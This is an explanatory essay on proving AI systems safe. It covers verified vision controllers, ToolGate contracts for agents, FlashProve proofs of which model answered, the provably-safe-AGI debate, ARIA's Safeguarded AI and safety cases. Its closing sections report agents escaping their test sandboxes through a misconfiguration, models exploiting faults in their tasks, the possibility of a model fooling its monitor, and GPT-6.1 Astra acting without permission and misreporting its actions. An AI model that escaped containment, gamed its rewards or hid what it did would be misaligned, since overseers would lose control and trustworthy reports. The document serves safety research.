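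All these methods need equations for how the system changes. When a network's input is a camera picture, the equations must also describe which picture the camera takes from each position, and nobody has a formula for that. Researchers have tried to work around this problem for TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing. A camera on an aircraft's wing photographs the runway, and TaxiNet estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and in which direction it points. A simple controller then steers the aircraft back towards the centre.

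In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford replaced the camera with a trained network, called a generator, that produces a plausible picture from the aircraft's position, its direction and a few numbers that represent everything else that varies. They joined the generator to the network that reads the pictures, forming one larger network that takes these values as inputs instead of pixels. Existing closed-loop tools could then prove that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre.

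The theorem covers only pictures that the generator can produce. If the generator's training pictures contained no skid marks, the proof doesn't cover a runway with skid marks. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how closely the generator could reproduce real examples from the simulator, but this test covers only the examples they tried. The generator is part of the trusted base, like the stop-sign network that served as a specification.

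Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues used probabilities instead in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They ran TaxiNet on a representative set of labelled pictures and recorded how often it confused one position or direction with another. They then replaced the camera and the network with a table of these error rates, which let them calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

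The result depends on whether errors in successive pictures are related. Suppose the network outputs "right of centre" for 1% of the pictures taken from the left, and three such errors in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway. If the errors are independent, the probability of three in a row is one in a million. But successive pictures are nearly identical, and a shadow that causes one error will probably cause the next two, so the probability could be close to 1%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also added guards that check for signs of an unreliable answer while the aircraft is moving, which improved the calculated safety.

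### Contracts for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools that search the web, write files or send messages, and each call is a place for a guard. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, give every tool t a contract {P} t {Q}. Their system keeps a table of facts it has accepted so far, such as "location: New York", which takes the place of a program's state. P is a condition on this table, and Q is a condition on the table and the tool's result. A call proceeds as follows:

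1. The language model signals that it needs a tool and describes the purpose.
2. A search program finds the ten tools whose descriptions fit best, and a small language model ranks them.
3. ToolGate removes the tools whose preconditions are false.
4. It runs one of the remaining tools and checks the postcondition on the result.
5. If the postcondition holds, ToolGate adds the result to the table. Otherwise it discards the result and tries another tool.

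ToolGate checks the conditions in these triples during each run rather than proving the triples, and it can check Q only after the tool has acted. It can discard a bad search result without harm, but it can't unsend an email by discarding the tool's result. The precondition therefore has to prevent irreversible mistakes, just as the braking guard tests the distance before it lets the car accelerate.

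Liu and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks. On three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, which uses real online services, these were the average success rates with GPT-5.2 as the language model:

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| ToolGate | 57.0% |
| ToolGate without preconditions | 52.5% |
| ToolGate without postconditions | 46.2% |
| ToolGate without either | 37.6% |
| ToolChain*, the best competing method | 51.5% |

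The improvement over ToolChain* involves few tasks. The benchmark has 33 tasks on managing code repositories, so success rates of 45.5% and 39.4% in that group correspond to 15 and 13 tasks. Removing all the checks has a much larger effect.

On the same benchmark, ToolGate rejected 29.4% of all tool calls, 17.6% for failing a precondition and 11.8% for failing a postcondition. Nearly half of the calls that failed a precondition contained invented values, such as an identifier for a file that didn't exist. In more than half of the calls that failed a postcondition, the tool had reported success but returned nothing. Language models often miss that kind of failure and continue as if the step had worked.

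The contracts in the worked examples check only the form of a result. For a search for tutorial videos on machine learning, the postcondition requires a list in which every video has a title and an address, so a list of cookery videos would pass. For a question about the weather in New York, ToolGate rejected a tool that returned the temperature and "sunny" because the humidity was missing, although the user hadn't asked for it, and then accepted another tool that returned all three. The contract requires only that the temperature be a number, so 720 degrees would have passed. Stricter contracts could catch some of these errors, but somebody has to write them, and the other benchmark, ToolBench, has more than 16,000 tools. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were largely static, so the tests may have missed problems such as rate limits and changing data.

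Contracts can give firmer guarantees about where an agent acts. For example, a tool that writes text to a file can have the precondition that the file is in a folder called `reports`, and the postcondition that the file contains the text and every other file is unchanged. The tool is a short ordinary program, so one can prove this triple for every file name and text, including names such as `reports/../payroll` that lead out of the folder. Then no output from the language model can make the tool overwrite the payroll.

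Since the triple holds for every text, it covers a file of good medical advice and a file of dangerous advice equally.

Calls that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. For example, an agent might read a confidential customer record and then email a summary to a stranger. To prevent this, the guard can keep a variable that becomes true as soon as the agent reads anything confidential, and make "the variable is false" a precondition for sending email outside the company. The invariant is simple, but the rule also blocks every harmless email outside the company after the agent reads its first confidential file.

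### Answers that come with a proof

For some questions, a checker can prove that a network's answer is correct. Suppose a network answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and also outputs the numbers −1 and 3. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, which is 6, so no common divisor can be greater than 6. The check takes only a little arithmetic and doesn't depend on how the network found its answer.

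In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues propose training models to prove their answers correct to a checking program that can ask them questions. For a random input, such a model should usually give a correct answer and convince the checker. When it fails, the user gets no verified answer. The protection against wrong answers is stronger because it applies to every input and every model, even one trained to deceive the checker.

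As with the AI-written proofs about ordinary software, readers of an AI-written mathematical proof in Lean have to trust Lean and the statement of the theorem, but not the AI. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude wrote a complete proof of the theorem in about eleven days, using only Lean's three standard axioms and no unproved placeholders. The short "proof" by Trail of Bits, by contrast, needed an extra axiom.

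These checks establish that one answer is correct but don't show whether the model's next answer will be. They also require a formal statement of the question.

### FlashProve

A different kind of proof shows that a particular computation took place. In November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype that proves which language model produced a reply. A customer who pays for an expensive model currently can't tell whether the provider or an intermediary has passed the request to a cheaper one.

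The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short mathematical fingerprint of the model's weights W. For each request x, it then returns the reply y with a proof that y is what the committed model outputs for x. The postcondition is y = f(W, x), where f is the network's calculation. The specification is the network itself, so a false statement from the committed model passes the check. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong writes that businesses would still have to evaluate accuracy and safety separately.

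Such proofs are practical because checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Suppose somebody claims that C is the product of two tables of numbers, A and B, each with n rows and n columns. Recomputing the product by the usual method takes n³ multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 3n² multiplications. If C is wrong, the results differ with a probability of at least one half, so a wrong table has less than one chance in a billion of passing the check with thirty random lists. A network's computation consists mostly of such table multiplications. FlashProve uses a more elaborate proof called a *zkSNARK*, which is short, quick to check and keeps the weights secret.

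Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports measurements for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each piece of text. On one H100 graphics processor, FlashProve handles about 110 pieces of text per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 pieces is 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. Preparing the commitment takes 39 minutes and is enough for about 16 million requests.

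Producing the proofs takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much graphics-processor time as processing the same text with standard software, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) ("Anthropic created a system for checking which AI model wrote" an answer). Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, was much slower, taking 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 pieces of text from the same model, which would take about nine seconds at FlashProve's speed.

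FlashProve can handle models of this size because each proof covers a single input, so there are no undecided ReLUs and no cases to split.

Rounding is a serious obstacle to using FlashProve with existing services. FlashProve works on a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring piece of text. Ordinary services use floating-point numbers and usually pick at random. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from floating-point software matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. A looser check accepts some deviations, so a passing reply may differ from what the model would have produced. Infobae adds that the prototype is limited to 1,024 pieces of text, far fewer than many conversations contain, and that the time taken to generate a proof might reveal something about the weights.

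The proof doesn't cover everything that users have to trust. The team proved in Lean that the protocol is sound and wrote a slow checker in Lean. The fast checker for everyday use is in C++ and has no such proof, although the two agreed on every test. Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't guarantee that its paper, Lean protocol and running code all describe the same system. Customers also need to get the commitment from someone they trust, because a dishonest provider could publish the fingerprint of the cheaper model under the expensive one's name.

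Anthropic expects outside evaluators to use FlashProve proofs to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's suggestion that the proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. If somebody proved a property of certain weights, a FlashProve proof would also show that a given reply came from those weights. The property would have to be about the whole-number version of the model, because FlashProve proves that version's calculations.

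## The dispute over proofs of safety for advanced AI

A guard on a car's brakes lets us prove something about the car without trusting the network that drives it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed guards for almost everything an advanced AI could use to cause harm. They called proof the only path to controlling *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches people at most tasks. Critics answered that nobody can write down the theorems this would require, and some added that the theorems couldn't be proved even in principle.

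### Provably safe systems

However clever an AI becomes, it can't prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. A small program can check a proof from an untrusted AI. Tegmark and Omohundro concluded that people should demand a proof of safety before letting an AI act.

Their plan starts with *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Such code comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a given specification, and graphics processors and other hardware would run nothing else. *Provable contracts* would extend the scheme to drones, laboratories and factories, where secure hardware would check each action against formal rules before a machine carried it out. Terrorists who wanted AGI to help them release a new virus would then be blocked at every stage. The design program would not output a molecule without a proof that it was safe for people, the DNA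 synthesis machine would not start without a proof, and the drones would not fly.

Tegmark and Omohundro expected that powerful deployed systems would generally not be neural networks, which they considered too messy to verify. In their plan, a neural network would discover an algorithm, and AI would then rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists such rewriting as a research goal, but notes that it may capture only part of what a network has learned. Similarly, a physicist can typically program a rocket's steering but not how they recognise their own mother.

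People would still write the specification, with AI's help, and AI would write the code and the proofs. Some evidence supported this forecast. An OpenAI system had proved 56.5% of the theorems in a standard collection in 2020, and a Meta system had proved 82.6% in 2022.

### A Hoare triple for the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the idea a more general form. The paper has 17 authors, among them Tegmark, Omohundro and Seshia. A *guaranteed safe* system has a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects. A *verifier* then shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. As a triple, the claim is

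{the world behaves as the model describes} AI system {the effects meet the specification}

In an example about translating programs from C to Rust, Dalrymple and colleagues themselves describe the world model as "pre-conditions".

The square root program had the precondition n ≥ 0, which a computer can check instantly. A world model has to give the starting conditions and how everything relevant responds to the AI over time. One can treat it as a second program that takes turns with the AI, and the specification as something that must stay true throughout. The same logic applies in both cases. If the precondition is false, the triple guarantees nothing, so a system with a valid proof can still do any amount of harm if the world model is wrong.

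Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide:

| Part | Level 0 | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | none, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: a model of causes and probabilities that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | none | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
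| Verifier | no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof that people can read and check |

Only verifiers at level 8 or above give strong guarantees. Level 8 requires a limit on how much a finite series of tests has left uncovered, and level 9 requires a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. The braking guard's verification reaches level 10 because its proof fits in a few lines, but its specification is only at level 3. A level 5 world model corresponds to the precondition "true".

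### People, viruses and the precondition

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, uses the DNA synthesis machine as a test case. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data, but mapping one millionth of a human brain took years and filled 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the request to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

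Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. Even a perfect knowledge of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. They would infer those facts from data and allow generously for uncertainty.

A reader of Dickson's essay objected in a comment that the proposal was much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. The only postcondition to prove is that the output contains no sequence on a given list, which is a property of ordinary code that compares letters. The reader is right about that example, but Tegmark and Omohundro did write of designs "provably safe for humans", and Dickson's objection to that claim stands. The check would also miss any pathogen not on the list, and much of the worry about advanced AI is that it could design new ones.

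Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as a range of possible actions and requiring the AI to be safe whichever one a person chooses. For example, the braking guard might have to allow for pedestrians running in any direction at up to 3 m/s. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 4 seconds to stop, and a pedestrian can run 12 m in that time, so the car can drive that fast only where nobody is within 12 m of its path. Even at 5 m/s it needs 3 m on each side, so it would hardly move in a busy street. Engineers could narrow the range by measuring how fast people run. For a chatbot, nobody knows how to describe a range of human reactions that covers what people might do but still lets the chatbot give useful answers.

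The guarantee can also account for uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a million and ten steps a second, this lower bound is 96% after an hour but practically zero after a thousand hours. ε must be estimated by observing the real system, so the guarantee is still subject to the limits of statistical testing.

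Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this would require sufficiently accurate world models to be possible. The argument is weaker than it sounds because a proof of safety needs more complete knowledge than a harmful plan does. A burglar needs only one way into a house and can try another window if the first is locked, but a proof that the house is secure has to cover every window. An AI could succeed with partial knowledge by correcting its mistakes along the way, and that knowledge might be spread over billions of weights that no auditor can read.

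Supporters of safety proofs are right that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that writing them down makes them easier to criticise. But people can test a system in the real world even when they can't write a model of that world.

### A formula for harm

Even with a perfect world model, someone would have to write the postcondition. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. This is hard to specify for the same reasons as harmless and honest text, because the harm depends on who follows the advice and the model's own beliefs are hard to find among its weights. Dickson adds that misinformation is hard even to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context.

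One way to avoid defining harm directly is to specify something measurable that usually accompanies it, such as the number of reported injuries. But an AI could reduce that number by preventing people from reporting injuries. Another way is to learn people's preferences from their choices, but even unlimited data may fit several different preferences. For example, someone who always takes the stairs may enjoy the exercise or be afraid of lifts. A third is to require a stricter condition than necessary, such as that the AI has no incentive to influence the outside world, but such an AI could do very few jobs.

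Proponents of safety proofs reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective. Training needs a number to optimise, but developers can use that number without claiming that it defines harm. A proof about the number would apply only to what it measures. Testing requires even less formality, since testers only have to recognise harm when they see it.

A more promising answer is to use AI systems, which could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates conflict. Anthropic's experiments with logic bugs showed that newer models are better at inferring unwritten rules. A person would still have to decide which candidate is right in those cases, and people disagree about harm far more than about what a decompression routine should do.

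Tegmark and Omohundro also recommend starting with easier problems, especially computer security. They consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. This is a good place to start, although that specification would still allow a thief to log in with a stolen password.

### Theorems about physical machines

Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Dickson points out that the result covered faults in the program's design, but not defective transistors or the physics of the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate only to about 40%.

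The proponents want to extend the proofs to the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the machine. They propose building up from simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a proof based on physics, and making the hardware erase its secret keys if anyone tampers with it.

Dickson asks how the owner of such a machine would know that it matches the one in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and the owner could have to take it apart to find out. He concludes that guarantees about physical machines would require continuous inspection. The proposed hardware makes inspection easier but doesn't replace it, because the only way to learn whether a seal detects every intruder is to try to get past it. Dickson's argument applies Fetzer's 1988 objection to a particular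 device.

Dickson applied the argument to chatbots, writing that a user cannot know whether a proof matches the system at the other end of an internet connection. This version has held up less well, because FlashProve can now show that a reply came from particular weights. The method takes a lot of computation and works only on a version of the model that uses whole numbers, and nobody yet has a proof that those weights are safe.

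Both sides use bridges as an example. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Dickson replies that structural models give estimates, not guarantees. The history shows that mathematical models can make things much safer, but engineers achieved this with measured strengths and safety margins, without proving that any bridge would stand. Dickson exaggerates the difference when he describes the proponents' goal as a failure rate of zero, because the definition of guaranteed safe AI also accepts an upper limit on the probability of harm.

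### What undecidability rules out

*On Controllability of AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, makes the stronger claim that even if someone built a safe system, nobody could prove it safe. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider cites incompleteness, incomputability and other limits to argue that complete control of an advanced AI is unattainable. Haider defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements.

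Rice's theorem rules out a checker that accepts every safe AI and rejects every unsafe one, but it does not rule out proofs about individual systems. The hardware in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan could reject any system without a proof, including some that are safe. Developers would then have to build systems they could prove safe.

A system can also be unpredictable and still provably meet a requirement. An interpreter, for example, runs whatever program a user types in. By Turing's theorem, no algorithm can predict in every case whether it will stop. But if the language has no command for deleting files, one can prove that the interpreter never deletes a file by checking each command. Haider's definition combines predicting what a system will do with proving that it meets a requirement, and the impossibility of the first does not rule out the second.

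Gödel's work does imply that a consistent proof system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Trust in the system must therefore come from outside it, but the same is true of the proofs about seL4 and of ordinary mathematics.

Yampolskiy's paper also quotes more practical doubts. One is that proving anything interesting about a system becomes practically impossible once the system is complex enough. This doesn't follow from undecidability, but it fits what verifiers have managed with transformers. It fits guarded systems poorly, because the proof about the brakes doesn't depend on the network's size. Another doubt is that hard guarantees are possible in "unpredictable and unknown environments". An unknown environment is a bigger obstacle than an unpredictable one. The proof about the car in a crosswind holds even when nobody can predict the wind, because it needs only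 a limit on how quickly the wind changes, but nobody could state such a limit for an unknown environment.

### ARIA changes its plan

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by David Dalrymple. The programme began in 2024 to build a *gatekeeper*, which would let an AI's output through only with a mathematical guarantee. ARIA hoped that successful trials in industry would help build agreement to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

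Nine British teams were to work on the applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In one project, Oxford researchers wanted to use AI to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries on the power grid. Grid operators had not adopted the technique because it lacked safety guarantees.

The plan changed in late 2025, when ARIA cancelled an £18 million grant for developing the necessary machine learning. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so the abilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA later dropped a second round of funding for physical applications because, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis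 that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A safer way of deploying AI is less useful once high-risk AI is available.

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, took over as director. In May 2026, she judged in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, now focuses on open-source tools that help AI agents write proofs, to be used first in computer security. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids and water systems, whose connections once ran over dedicated wires and now cross the internet.

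This work has a precedent in HACMS, an earlier American defence research programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter. By December 2026, ARIA was inviting teams, on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking each result.

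ARIA gave the pace of AI and the lack of political agreement as its reasons, and never said that guarantees for physical systems were impossible. Its existing projects on such guarantees will continue to their scheduled end, and its theorists still work on systems that contain neural networks. But ARIA will not run the large trial it had planned for the original idea.

### Cheap proofs, mostly about software

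*Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) describes the Beneficial AI Foundation's effort to verify the code and protocols of the messaging app Signal. People write the specifications, and AI agents can write the proofs.

One of the theorems is about a function that reduces a large number modulo p, which means keeping the remainder after division by p. The program stores the number in five 64-bit parts. The theorem has no precondition, and its postcondition requires that the output equal the input modulo p and that the output and each of its parts stay within set limits. This is the kind of specification Hoare described. The foundation's VeriLib site also lists every axiom and skipped proof behind a result, which would have exposed the gaps in Cryspen's proofs much earlier.

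Clark Barrett, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, has co-founded a company, &Truth, to verify software with Lean, as Metz reports.

Tegmark and Omohundro correctly predicted that AI would soon make proofs much easier to produce. Within three years, AI was writing enormous proofs about compression libraries and operating systems, for which a short specification existed or people could write one. The other part of their forecast has not come true. The most powerful AI systems in use are still neural networks, and nobody has turned one into proof-carrying code.

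Dickson expected AI to help with theorem proving, but thought that it would not help much against serious AI threats before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. That view was too pessimistic about attacks on software, but it still holds for viruses and misinformation, where the obstacle is modeling the system or specifying what to prove. Hatfield-Dodds welcomed AI-written verified software, but denied that it could replace work on the safety of AI itself.

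### Safety cases

AI developers have begun to offer a different kind of argument, called a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system would be acceptably safe. The evidence can include a proof. For the braking car, a safety case could combine the proof about the guard with measurements of the brakes on wet roads and a record of how often the camera's distance estimates are wrong.

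Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make about an advanced AI:

- it is unable to cause a catastrophe;
- the measures that control it are strong enough;
- it is trustworthy even though it could do harm;
- credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and draws on that experience to criticise the versions proposed for AI.

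On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines called *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* after several incidents in which its agents escaped from their test environments. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes their three parts: training that discourages misbehaviour, containment and monitoring. The guidelines recommend penalising models that exploit faults in their tasks, keeping records that nobody can alter, and pausing a run automatically when a monitor detects something dangerous. They cover only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

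OpenAI had already paused training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with extra safeguards. According to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, outside evaluators reported several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems three weeks later. Developers have to revise a safety case when they receive evidence like this.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment (its tendency to act as people intend) to prevent harm. The company therefore uses several layers of protection. Like TaxiNet's errors in successive pictures, the layers' failures may not be independent, because a model clever enough to escape the sandbox may well be better than average at fooling the monitor.

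Containment comes closest to having a postcondition, for example that no data leaves the training computers except through listed channels. Sandboxes and virtual machines are ordinary software, so the methods used to verify seL4 could apply to them. OpenAI instead describes testing them by having its strongest models try to break out. A proof would not necessarily have prevented the escape that led to the pause. Singh reports that the model exploited a misconfiguration, which a proof about the sandbox's code would not have ruled out unless it also covered the settings.

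The other layers are much harder to put into a formula. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and was not always honest about what it had done. Whether an action goes too far depends on what the user would have agreed to. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts whether OpenAI's safety-case guidelines are enough, but thinks that following them fully would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice.

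Tegmark and Omohundro had compared their plan to the approval of new drugs. Developers would have to prove that a system met agreed standards, and the hardware would enforce the rule. OpenAI's leaders also put the burden on developers in a proposal that InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence") reported on 1 December. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI would base those levels mainly on how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify its published figures. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.
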